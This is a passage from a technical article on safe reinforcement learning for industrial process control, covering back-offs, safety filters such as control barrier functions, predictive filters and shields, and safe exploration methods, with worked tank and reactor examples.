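When *z* = 1, these constraints force *y* = *x*, and when *z* = 0, they force *y* = 0. Writing every unit this way makes the whole network part of a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which solvers can find the true optimum. *Optimal control via linearizable deep learning* extends the construction to recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs. In 2019, *CAQL* showed that exact optimization over a sufficiently expressive value network gave better policies than approximate searches such as gradient ascent, but it did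 not address safety limits.

Exact optimization takes more computation as the neural network grows, because each unit can add a yes-or-no variable. In a supply chain where any site can ship to any other, 20 sites give 400 possible shipments, and a value network that takes the action as an input needs an entry for each shipment. *Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (2021) avoided these extra inputs by training a smaller network that takes only the state.

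The method is certain to keep the action within a known limit at every step, as long as the solver finds a feasible action. A limit on the reactor's temperature is harder to enforce, because the solver needs a model to predict how the temperature will respond. Any error in that model again requires a back-off. If the solver checks only the next step, the reactor can also leave its viability kernel, so the solver would need something like Pan and colleagues' prediction of the worst future violation.

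The 2025 survey, which Tsay and two of the researchers behind the back-off methods co-wrote, still presents these four as its main examples of constrained reinforcement learning in process engineering, and concludes that hard guarantees need significant further research. Devarakonda and colleagues likewise list uncertainty among the outstanding challenges. One newer approach gives the learner less freedom. Many plants follow a hand-written recipe of operating steps, carried out by simple linear controllers. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), reinforcement learning adjusts only the parameters of the recipe and its controllers. The paper reports that this needs much less data than standard reinforcement learning and handles constraints better. The tuned recipe is also easier for engineers to interpret than a neural network.

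### When the error distribution is wrong

The reactor's 3.6 K back-off is correct only if the error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 K. Suppose the controller keeps the expected temperature exactly 3.6 K below the limit and the errors are independent. If the standard deviation is 1.5 K, about 40% of runs exceed 327 K, compared with the intended 1%. If the standard deviation is 1 K but the reactor runs 1 K hotter on average than the model predicts, about 25% do.

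The shape of the distribution also affects how often and how far runs exceed the limit. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom looks much like a normal distribution near the centre but produces more extreme values. When it is scaled to the same standard deviation of 1 K, about 22% of runs exceed the limit with the 3.6 K back-off, and a violating step is on average 1.9 K over, compared with 0.25 K under the normal distribution. A test of single steps could easily miss the difference, because with the 2.3 K back-off 1.4% of steps would exceed the limit, close to the expected 1%.

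The Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but the safety margin it requires is impractically large. The margin is about 10 standard deviations for a 1% risk, and about 77 if that 1% is divided among 60 steps. With a standard deviation of 1 K, the larger margin would be 77 K in a band 6 K wide. The inequality also requires the true variance, and an estimate from 32 batches can be far too low if most of the variance comes from rare events that none of those batches contained.

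Counting violations in simulated runs avoids choosing a formula for the tail, but the simulator still assumes distributions for its random inputs. Pan, Petsagkourakis, Mowbray and their colleagues drew all the random parameters, disturbances and starting conditions in their tests from normal distributions, so their violation rates do not cover a stuck valve or a contaminated feed. Mowbray and colleagues warn that performance is likely to deteriorate even if a batch only starts from a state that the training distribution describes poorly, which is a simple case of distribution shift.

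A chance constraint also doesn't limit how severe the tolerated violations can be. *Distributional constrained reinforcement learning for supply chain optimization* (2023) combines constrained training with methods that learn the whole distribution of outcomes. Other supply-chain researchers constrain the *conditional value at risk*, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. According to Bloor and colleagues, this greatly improved worst-case profits, often with only a small loss in average profit. On a reactor, such a constraint could account for how far the temperature exceeds 327 K, but estimating the conditional value at risk takes many simulated runs, since the worst 1% of 1,000 runs is only ten runs.

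## How does a safety filter stop an unsafe action?

A safety filter uses a model to check whether each action the policy proposes could lead to a constraint violation, then sends the plant either the original action or a corrected one. It does this during both training and use, whereas penalties, Lagrange multipliers and most back-offs shape the policy during training and do not check its actions afterwards. The filter does not depend on how the policy was trained. According to *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the same filter could supervise a human driver.

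*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the check as a function that returns 1 for a verified action and 0 for any other. It may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. An action passes if every state it could lead to is within the limits and has at least one verified action. The second condition keeps the plant inside its viability kernel, the set of states from which it can still avoid failure. A plant that starts in a verified state therefore always has a verified action, provided the model covers everything the plant can do.

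Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) add in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that a filter should intervene only when necessary. They favour filters because testing alone cannot cover the many rare but dangerous situations.

### Control barrier functions

Suppose a tank's level rises by 0.1 m per step for each unit of net inflow (inflow minus outflow). The limit is 2.0 m, the level is 1.9 m and the outflow is 1. The policy proposes an inflow of 3, which would raise the level to 2.1 m.

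Suppose the filter lets the level rise by at most half of the remaining margin in each step. The margin is 0.1 m, so the level may rise by 0.05 m, which allows a net inflow of 0.5. The filter cuts the inflow from 3 to 1.5, and the level rises to 1.95 m. At the next step, the filter allows an inflow of at most 1.25, which raises the level to 1.975 m. The level can keep approaching 2.0 m but never passes it.

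This rule is a simple *control barrier function*. The function *h* measures the remaining margin, here 2.0 minus the level, and the filter requires

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, h(s_t)$$

with α = 0.5. A larger α lets the level approach the limit faster, and at α = 1 the filter would allow an inflow of 2, which takes the level to exactly 2.0 m in one step. The literature usually writes the rule in continuous time, for a system whose state changes at the rate *m*(*s*) + *b*(*s*)*a*:

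$$\nabla h(s)\,\big(m(s) + b(s)\,a\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(s))$$

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes under action *a*. The right side is the fastest permitted loss of margin, which shrinks to zero at the limit. Because the action enters this inequality linearly, finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, which solvers handle quickly.

The rule works only if every state it counts as safe has at least one available action that satisfies it. Suppose the tank has a slow valve that moves in whole units, by at most one unit per step. At a level of 1.9 m, the rule requires an inflow of 1.5 or less, but if the last inflow was 4, the valve can't go below 3. The level rises to 2.1 m, and the filter can't prevent this. A valid barrier function for this tank must account for the valve's position as well as the level.

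An engineer can work out a valid barrier function for a tank by hand. For a general nonlinear system, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* that a valid function needs a complex form. *Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2023) instead learns the function by training a neural network on data from safe and unsafe operation, and applies the method to a chemical process. Its theory has to account for the network's errors on states outside the data. A well-run plant also has few records of unsafe operation to learn from.

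### Predictive filters and the backup plan

A predictive safety filter does not need a formula for the margin. At each step it looks for a complete plan that begins as close as possible to the proposed action and ends somewhere safe:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}} \ \|a_0 - a^{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{l+1} = g(s_l, a_l), \quad s_l \text{ within limits}, \quad s_L \in \mathbb{M}$$

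Here *g* is the plant model and *L* the number of steps in the plan. The *terminal set* 𝕄 contains states in which a known, simple controller can hold the plant indefinitely. The filter solves nearly the same problem as MPC, but it minimizes the change to the policy's proposed action instead of maximizing the plan's performance.

In the tank with the slow valve, the terminal set can be every state with a level of at most 2.0 m and an inflow of at most 1, because the outflow then carries away everything that comes in. Suppose the level is 1.4 m, the last inflow was 4 and the policy proposes 5. The level would rise to 1.8 m, so a filter that checked only the next step would accept the action. But the valve would then need four steps to get down to 1, and the level would peak at 2.4 m, so no acceptable plan begins with 5. If the inflow instead stays at 4 and then falls by one unit per step,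 the level rises to 1.7, 1.9 and then 2.0 m, where it stays. The filter therefore sends 4 to the valve.

The filter executes the plan's first action and stores the rest. If the solver finds no new plan at the next step, the filter follows the stored one until the plant reaches the terminal set or the solver succeeds again. With an exact model, one feasible plan at the start is therefore enough to keep the plant within the limit for the whole run. When the model is statistical, the 2018 paper's version keeps the plant safe with a chosen probability, much like a chance constraint.

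On real equipment, the solver sometimes fails anyway. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested a predictive filter on a small drone and softened the limits, using linear and quadratic penalties for violations, so that every step had a solution. Softening improved the simulation results and was necessary for the real experiments to succeed, but a softened filter no longer rules out violations.

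### Control-invariant sets computed in advance

The predictive filter solves an optimization problem at every step. An engineer can do the work beforehand by computing a *control-invariant set*, a set of states from each of which some action keeps the plant inside the set. The viability kernel is the largest such set within the limits. For the slow-valve tank, a small table describes it completely:

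| Last inflow | Highest level from which the tank can stay within 2.0 m |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | 2.0 m |
| 3 | 1.9 m |
| 4 | 1.7 m |
| 5 | 1.4 m |

The filter now needs only a lookup. From 1.4 m, an inflow of 5 leads to 1.8 m, which is above the 1.4 m in the last row, so the filter rejects it. An inflow of 4 leads to 1.7 m, which is just allowed.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) built a filter of this kind and tried it on real hardware. In their view, online checks are often too slow for machines that act many times a second, so they use MPC before training to find which combinations of state and action satisfy the constraints and keep the machine inside its viability kernel. During training and in use, if a proposed action falls outside this set, the filter moves it back onto the set.

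Schäfer and colleagues tested the filter on a nonlinear laboratory rig with one degree of freedom, and report that the policy explored successfully and training converged stably. The test matters because most filters for learning controllers have been tried only in simulation, and a real machine is hardest to keep within its limits early in training, when actions are nearly random. But the result is weak evidence about larger systems. A machine with one degree of freedom has few state variables, so the offline calculation can cover its states finely, while a chemical reactor or distillation column has many more variables.

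*Integrating Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Rehrl and Huber, 2026) describes a method without a hard filter. During training, the method predicts a few steps ahead and penalizes the policy for constraint violations in the prediction. On a simulated helicopter rig, the penalty substantially reduced violations but did not rule them out.

In *Control Invariant Set Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) first train a policy offline, using a process model and an invariant set that limits where the policy explores and reduces the amount of data needed. Since no amount of training covers every situation, the controller continues learning during operation whenever the policy's action would break the safety constraint. They apply the method to a chemical reactor but assume that the set is already available. Finding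 the set takes most of the effort, although graph-based and data-based methods exist.

### Shields built from temporal logic

Some safety rules concern the order of events. Suppose a feed pump that has stopped must stay off for at least two more steps, to protect its motor. In linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, the engineer can write this rule together with the level limit:

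$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{level} \le 2.0) \ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{stop} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{off} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{off}\big)$$

**G** means "always" and **X** means "at the next step". A *shield* is a filter that enforces such a formula. Software first turns the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks how many more steps the pump has to stay off. It then combines the automaton with an abstract model of the tank, in which the level and the inflow take only a few values. For example, 21 levels, 6 inflows and 3 automaton states give 378 combinations. The software deletes every combination that breaks the rule, then repeatedly narrows down the rest, as in the calculation of a viability kernel. Any action that leads to a surviving combination is safe.

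The abstract model can be crude, but it must cover everything the real tank could do. If one value stands for all levels between 1.8 and 1.9 m, the shield must assume the tank is at the most dangerous level in that range.

In one of the earliest shields, which Krasowski and colleagues attribute to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), the policy ranks several actions by preference and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The method suits only small problems because the computation needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, and the computation needed for checking grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Ten process variables with 20 values each give about 10 trillion combinations.

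### Masking, replacing and projecting

Once a filter can distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, it can stop the unsafe ones in three ways, according to Krasowski and colleagues. *Masking* restricts the policy's choice to safe actions in advance, so it can't propose an unsafe one. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it, such as a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller. *Projection* moves an unsafe action to the closest safe one.

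For the tank with the fast valve, the level is 1.9 m, the valve can deliver 0 to 5 units and the half-margin rule allows up to 1.5:

| Method | Policy's output is 3 | Policy's output is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, by rescaling 0–5 to 0–1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Replacement with a failsafe controller that closes the valve | 0 | 1 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | anything from 0 to 1.5 | 1 |
| Projection | 1.5 | 1 |

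Masking is simplest with discrete actions: the program sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose a rescaling like the one in the table, but only for box-shaped ranges with the same centre. This rescaling changes every action, including safe ones. Projection changes actions the least, but it requires an optimization at each step, and during training the policy tries actions on the edge of the safe range far more often than those inside it. A failsafe controller requires the least computation and may be the only option in complex, time-critical situations.

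Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods with five learning algorithms on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated drone. None of the filtered policies violated its constraints, and replacement performed best on average, ahead of the method that makes the smallest correction. They note that random replacement encourages exploration. But the goal in both tasks is an equilibrium deep inside the safe region, so a crude replacement does little harm to performance. Plants often earn the most close to a limit, where a filter that shuts the valve when 1.5 units would have been safe could lose a lot of production.

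Some safety filters replace an unsafe action with a random or fixed safe one. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) criticize this approach in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* because it ignores how different safe actions affect later performance. Their shield for discrete problems simulates safe futures and updates the estimated values of the available actions before the policy chooses one.

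### Learning from proposed or executed actions

Suppose the agent selects an inflow of 3, the filter cuts it to 1.5, and the level rises to 1.95 m. The learning algorithm can record that the selected inflow of 3 led to this level, which is true of the tank and filter together, or that the reduced inflow of 1.5 led to it, which is true of the tank alone.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording the proposed action for *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's choices. The executed action may suit *off-policy* algorithms better, since they can learn from actions that another controller chose. An algorithm trained only on proposed actions never learns that 3 is dangerous, because the filter prevents 3 from being executed. One trained only on executed actions has no data on what follows a proposal of 3, so its estimate for 3 can be badly wrong.

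Projection can also make different unsafe proposals indistinguishable to the learner. At 1.9 m, proposals of 2, 3 and 5 all become 1.5, so they lead to the same level and earn the same reward. A learner that proposes 5 therefore gets no sign that 3 would be closer to the safe range. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and analyses it for two designs. One treats the filter as part of the plant, and the learner estimates the value of proposed actions. The other treats the filter as the last layer of the policy, and the learner calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed action.

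Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best achievable return. For algorithms that use randomized policies and estimate only the value of states, even the individual updates are identical. The designs differ for deterministic policies. When the filter is part of the plant, a perfect value estimate would be flat across proposals of 2, 3 and 5, but errors in a real estimate can leave a slope that the learner can follow. When the filter is part of the policy, the calculated effect of changing the proposal from 5 to 4.9 is exactly zero, however accurate the value estimate is.

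The usual remedy is to charge the policy for the size of the correction:

$$\text{penalty} = w\,\big(a^{\text{proposed}} - a^{\text{executed}}\big)^2$$

With *w* = 1, proposals of 2, 3 and 5 incur penalties of 0.25, 2.25 and 12.25, which again push the learner towards the safe range. The filter still enforces the limit, so a poorly chosen weight affects performance rather than safety. This makes the choice of weight much less critical than when the penalty itself has to prevent violations.

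Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system, with seven training runs each. Without a remedy, deterministic policies often performed better when the filter was treated as part of the plant, and several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge. With either a penalty for corrections or a second network that predicts future penalties, putting the filter inside the policy worked as well as or better than treating it as part of the plant on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. In the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles, these remedies slightly reduced the performance of randomized policies. On the pendulum, large penalty weights could considerably reduce performance when the filter was part of the plant.

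Given these results, for most plants I would start by treating the filter as part of the plant and adding a small correction penalty.

 The extra computing time of the second design is hard to justify unless a test shows a clear gain.

Two papers use records of both the proposed and the executed action. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the value estimate on the executed action, passes the next proposal through the filter before estimating its value, and penalizes the policy for proposals that break the barrier condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) gives another reason to keep proposals close to the safe range. Its filter relies on a linear approximation around the proposed action, so large corrections are less accurate than small ones.

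### The ethylene glycol column

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Safety Mechanism for Industrial Process Control* (2026) also stores both actions. It simulates a distillation column that purifies ethylene glycol, in which five cooperating agents each control one variable: the steam to the reboiler, the reflux to the top, the flow drawn from the bottom, the flow drawn from the side, or the temperature of the cooled side stream. The agents train together with shared information but act separately.

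The safety mechanism monitors the liquid level at the bottom of the column and the purity of the product, and corrects the agents' actions to protect both. The training algorithm uses the record of these interventions, along with a term that limits how far each update can change the policy. After 40 days of training, the column produced 5.72% more than under human operation, average net profit was 49.26% higher, and purity stayed within its limit throughout.

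The simulation is closer to a real chemical plant than a pendulum or a drone is, and the filter protects a quality limit and an equipment limit at the same time. The profit figure needs some care because net profit is what remains after costs, and a modest change in output or steam use can change it by a large percentage. The comparison with human operation does not separate the effect of the filter from that of the learning algorithm, or show how MPC would have performed. A real column also has other limits, such as pressure, that a mechanism based on level and purity does not directly protect.

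### When the outlet is blocked

All of these guarantees depend on the model. In the earlier example of the tank with the fast valve, the filter cut the inflow to 1.5 at a level of 1.9 m, based on a modelled outflow of 1. If a partly blocked outlet has reduced the true outflow to 0.2, the net inflow is 1.3 instead of 0.5, and the level reaches 2.03 m, exceeding the limit even though the filter's calculation was correct.

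If the policy keeps outputting a higher inflow than the filter allows and nobody corrects the filter's model, the level continues to rise. The half-margin rule now requires the excess to halve at each step, and the filter sets an inflow that would achieve this if the outflow were 1. The level rises to 2.10 m, then 2.13 m, and settles at 2.16 m. The slow valve makes the fault worse. Starting from 1.4 m with an inflow of 4, the plan that should have stopped the level at 2.0 m takes it to 2.32 m by the time the inflow is down to 1, and the level is still rising by 8 cm per step. A separate shutdown system with its own level sensor would not depend on the filter's incorrect model.

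The engineer can instead design the filter for any outflow between 0 and 1. At 1.9 m, the filter then allows an inflow of only 0.5, so even a complete blockage cannot take the level over the limit. In normal operation, though, the inflow can match the outflow of 1 only while the level is 1.8 m or lower, which leaves the top 20 cm of the tank unused.

Even the original half-margin rule tolerates some drop in the outflow, since an inflow of 1.5 is safe at 1.9 m as long as the outflow is at least 0.5. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a *perfect* filter as one that intervenes only when the proposed action would take the plant out of the largest safe set. For this tank, a perfect filter would allow an inflow of 2, which is safe only if the outflow does not drop at all. The paper proves that a policy trained and used with a perfect filter can reach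 the same return as the best safe policy, and it states that an overly restrictive set can limit performance. Both points are correct for a known plant, but a filter that is perfect for its model leaves no room for errors in that model.

The filter needs bounds on the disturbance. Gruber and Althoff, in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, describe building filters for large systems without knowing these bounds in advance as an unresolved issue. Their approach fits a linear model consistent with every measurement in a finite data set, then computes a safe backup from that model. However, if the outlet was never blocked during data collection, the fitted model may not allow for a blockage.

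Other researchers try to recover the performance lost to conservative filters. With backup barrier functions, the safe set consists of the states from which a given backup controller can keep the plant safe, so a conservative controller gives a small set. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* trains an additional backup policy to enlarge this set. The thesis *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning* finds that fixed shields often make robots too conservative to learn well, and adds a supervising agent that adjusts the shield's parameters during operation. The second approach needs caution in a plant because the shield then also depends on a learned component.

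### Larger plants and learned filters

The four kinds of filter differ in when they do their computing. Shields and precomputed sets need most of it before operation starts, and the work grows very quickly with the number of variables. Predictive filters represent the safe set only implicitly, by searching for a backup plan. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* argues that they therefore scale better than methods that compute the whole set offline. However, they must solve an optimization problem at every step, which is a problem for a robot that acts hundreds of times a second but much less of one for a reactor that acts every 25 seconds.

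For a large plant, the model is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the solver. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) note that predictive filters usually rely on physical equations or Gaussian processes, which limits how far they scale. They instead use groups of neural networks that also estimate how uncertain their predictions are.

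Some recent methods train the filter itself by reinforcement learning. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second policy sets a boundary between safe and unsafe actions at each step, and the filter moves any unsafe action to the safe side. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter receives a reward for leaving safe actions almost unchanged and a fixed penalty for any violation, regardless of its size. The engineer again has to choose weights that prioritize safety over the other terms.

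*FAITH* (2026) tested a learned filter. Policies trained through a fixed copy of it scored 99.98% for safety in one simulated environment and 100% in another. When the policy did not learn to adapt to the filter, its return fell and safety got slightly worse, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which then filled the training data. Safety also got worse when the maximum penalty in training was cut to a quarter. A learned filter can therefore be very reliable in the conditions it was tested in, but its safety depends on training data and penalty weights, as an ordinary policy's does.

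## How can a controller learn without breaking limits while it explores?

A safety filter with a correct model of the plant can protect it during training, but engineers often turn to a learning controller because they lack a good model. The controller must then learn what its actions do through *exploration*, which means taking actions that do not currently look best. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that common exploration rules choose actions at random or rate untried ones optimistically, without accounting for danger. In the stirred-tank reactor, an optimistic learner would try the warmest cooling water because it had never tried it. Programmers can forbid known hazards by hand, but this works only when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them.

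### Why experience alone cannot clear an untried action

Two reactors could respond identically to every action tried so far, yet water at 302 K could be harmless in one and start a runaway in the other. The controller cannot tell from past data which reactor it is running. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore calls pure trial and error hopeless when mistakes are irreparable.

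Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake. A learner counts as successful if its average loss per step shrinks towards zero, which allows 100 mistakes in the first 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues instead judge a learner by the product of its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks accumulate as they do under a chance constraint on the whole run.

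The learner studied by Plaut and colleagues can ask a mentor, such as an experienced operator, what to do. It also relies on similarity between states, so an action that the mentor chose at 324.0 K is probably nearly as safe at 324.1 K. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a learner either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour comes from a sufficiently simple class of policies, however, both the rate of questions and the learner's extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to systems in which actions permanently change the state.

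Without a mentor, the learner can decline to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies this option and proves that it fails when every situation is far from anything familiar, because the learner then has no safe way to discover which actions help. Plaut also assumes that abstaining is always safe. On a plant, abstaining would usually mean handing control to a trusted conventional controller, since doing nothing can be dangerous in a reactor that needs cooling.

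Every method of safe exploration therefore needs some knowledge that the learner did not get by trial and error:

| Approach | What the engineer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Asking a mentor | A competent operator, and situations similar enough for advice to carry over |
| Gaussian-process exploration | A safe starting setting and a bound on how sharply results can vary |
| Lyapunov-based learning | A measure of distance from safe operation, and a way to check that it falls |
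| Exploration with a learned model | Safe starting policies and bounds on the plant's behaviour |
| Offline learning | Operating records that include good actions |
| Restricted recipes | A sequence of operating steps and trusted ranges for its settings |

### One decision in Gaussian-process exploration

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a flying drone's controller with a method called SafeOpt. They needed no model of the drone, only a controller that already flew it safely, and they report no failures during the experiments. The method repeats four steps:

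1. Run a safe setting on the real system and measure the result.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results to predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every untested setting.
3. Classify a setting *a* as safe if its pessimistic bound, μ(*a*) − βσ(*a*), is above the safety threshold.
4. Among the safe settings, keep those that might be the best and those whose test might show that further settings are safe. Test whichever has the most uncertain result.

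Suppose an engineer wants to raise the gain of the reactor's temperature controller so it reacts more strongly to errors. Too much gain could make the temperature overshoot. The safety measure is the margin between 327 K and the highest temperature in a test run, and it must not fall below zero. A run at a gain of 2.0 leaves a margin of 3 K.

Before this test, the Gaussian process assumed a margin of zero with a standard deviation of 2 K. It also assumes that the results at two gains have a correlation of ρ = exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the difference between the gains. Ignoring measurement noise, the prediction for another gain is

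$$\mu = 3\rho, \qquad \sigma = 2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

With β = 2, the bounds are:

| Gain | Mean margin (K) | Pessimistic bound (K) | Optimistic bound (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| 2.8 | 2.2 | −0.6 | 4.9 |
| 3.0 | 1.8 | −1.4 | 5.0 |

The algorithm rejects a gain of 3.0 because the margin there could plausibly be negative, even though the mean prediction is well above zero. It instead tests 2.6, the safe gain whose margin is most uncertain. If the measured margin is 2 K, the pessimistic bounds at 2.8 and 3.0 rise to 1.1 and 0.2 K, so both gains become available. If the margin is only 0.5 K, the bound at 2.8 falls to −0.7 K and the search goes no further in that direction.

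A controller that explores states rather than settings must also be able to return from each new state. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires this, and also requires each new state to be safe and reachable through safe states. The reactor at 326 K with a lot of unreacted material would pass a temperature check but fail the return requirement.

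### How far to trust the confidence bounds

The decision to test a gain of 2.6 depended on the assumed correlation. If the margin can change twice as quickly with the gain, the pessimistic bound at 2.6 falls from 0.3 K to −2.0 K, and only gains up to about 2.3 are safe. A single measurement cannot show which assumption is right.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, find that most practical uses of SafeOpt lose its safety guarantee. The proof requires a particular value of β that changes as data arrive, but implementations usually replace it with a constant such as 2. A valid β requires an upper bound on the function's *RKHS norm*, a number that measures how complex and variable the function is, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive that bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. In their simulations, an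 invalid bound led to significant safety violations. Setting the bound very high as a precaution can make exploration too cautious (*PACSBO*, 2024).

The alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to choose promising tests. Safety depends on two other numbers, the largest possible measurement error *E* and the fastest rate *L* at which the result can change. After measuring a margin *y* at a setting *a*, the engineer can test *a*′ if

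$$y - E - L\,|a'-a| \ge 0$$

With a margin of 3 K, an error of at most 0.2 K and a change of at most 4 K per unit of gain, the search may go up to a gain of 2.7. An engineer can question these numbers more easily than an RKHS norm, and may be able to derive *L* from physics or a detailed simulation. However, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes *L* as similarly hard to estimate as the RKHS norm and proposes estimating the norm from data instead. I prefer LoSBO's assumptions for a plant because process engineers can check them, but a wrong value of *L* would invalidate the guarantee, as a wrong norm would.

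LoSBO also searches a grid of settings, which soon grows too large as parameters are added. Fiedler and colleagues therefore offer a variant without a grid for moderately large problems. Neither version is practical for tuning the thousands of weights in a neural network.

### Lyapunov functions and the unstable reactor

A *Lyapunov function* resembles the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves towards the target. For a simplified reactor whose only state is its temperature, with a target of 324 K, one candidate is

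$$L(T) = (T-324)^2$$

At 326 K, *L* is 4. If every action makes *L* smaller, the temperature can never leave the range from 322 to 326 K, which lies inside the permitted band. A learner can therefore explore freely among actions that reduce *L*. It is hard to find a suitable function for a system with several variables, and to know beforehand which actions reduce it.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier approaches. Berkenkamp and others (2017) learn a model of the system and define safety as Lyapunov stability, but their method assumes access to a simulator that can generate data on request. Chow and others (2019) use Lyapunov functions to keep each policy update within the constraints, and their analysis is for discrete states and actions.

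*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor* (Neto, Capron and colleagues, 2025) takes its Lyapunov function from the learning algorithm. Many algorithms estimate *V*(*s*), the expected return from state *s*, or *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return after taking action *a* in that state. Neto and colleagues use −*V* or −*Q* as the Lyapunov function and add constraints to training that keep it positive and stop it from rising over time.

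The idea makes sense when rewards are negative tracking errors. The value −*V* is then the total discounted error still to come, which is zero at the target. In a deterministic system, it falls at each step where the current error is more than 1 − γ times that total (1% of the total for a discount factor of 0.99).

Neto and colleagues added the constraints to four standard algorithms and compared each with its original version and with nonlinear MPC. All four achieved higher returns, less overshoot and less variation with the constraints. Less overshoot helps keep an unstable reactor within its limits, but stability does not guarantee that it stays there. If the reward contains only a concentration error, −*V* can fall steadily while the temperature passes 327 K. The constraints also apply to a neural network's estimate, which is least accurate early in training, when exploration is most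 dangerous. The study is good evidence that the constraints make control more stable, but it does not show that a learner could safely start on a real reactor.

### ActSafe and exploration with a learned model

As and colleagues wanted to extend safe exploration from a few controller settings to complete policies. ActSafe learns a model of how the system responds, and treats every model *f* consistent with the data as possible. The algorithm may run a policy π only if its expected cost stays within the cap *d* under the worst of these models:

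$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{M}}\ J_C(\pi, f) \le d$$

ActSafe ignores the reward at first. It runs the permitted policy expected to visit the states where the model is most uncertain. The new data rule out some possible models, which makes the worst case less severe and allows more policies. Suppose the cost cap is 5 and a fast policy has a predicted cost of 4 but a worst case of 7. Data from a slower policy might lower that worst case to 4.8, which would permit the fast policy. After a fixed number of runs, the algorithm starts to maximize the reward. A learner that pursued the reward from the beginning might never collect the data needed to show that the best policy stays within the cap.

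The ActSafe paper by As and colleagues proves that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs during learning meets the cap. The proof assumes at least one safe starting policy and known bounds on how sharply the dynamics and cost can vary. It also assumes a bound on the RKHS norm, so Fiedler and colleagues' criticism applies here too. The cap applies only to expected cost, so unless the cap is zero, individual runs can still exceed the temperature limit.

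In two simulated balancing tasks, ActSafe incurred no constraint cost during ten exploratory runs. A version that used only its average prediction did incur cost, but it earned a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used several neural networks instead of the Gaussian process and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. It then had far fewer violations than the other methods, but only after a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which nothing enforced safety. At one step every 25 seconds, this warm-up would take 58 days on the stirred-tank reactor.

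A plant that already has a working controller could start from it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that explores optimistically but falls back on a cautious existing policy when necessary to maintain safety. The paper proves that SOOPER is safe throughout learning and reports successful tests on real hardware. This approach seems to suit industry better than a long unprotected warm-up.

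### Learning from simulators and operating records

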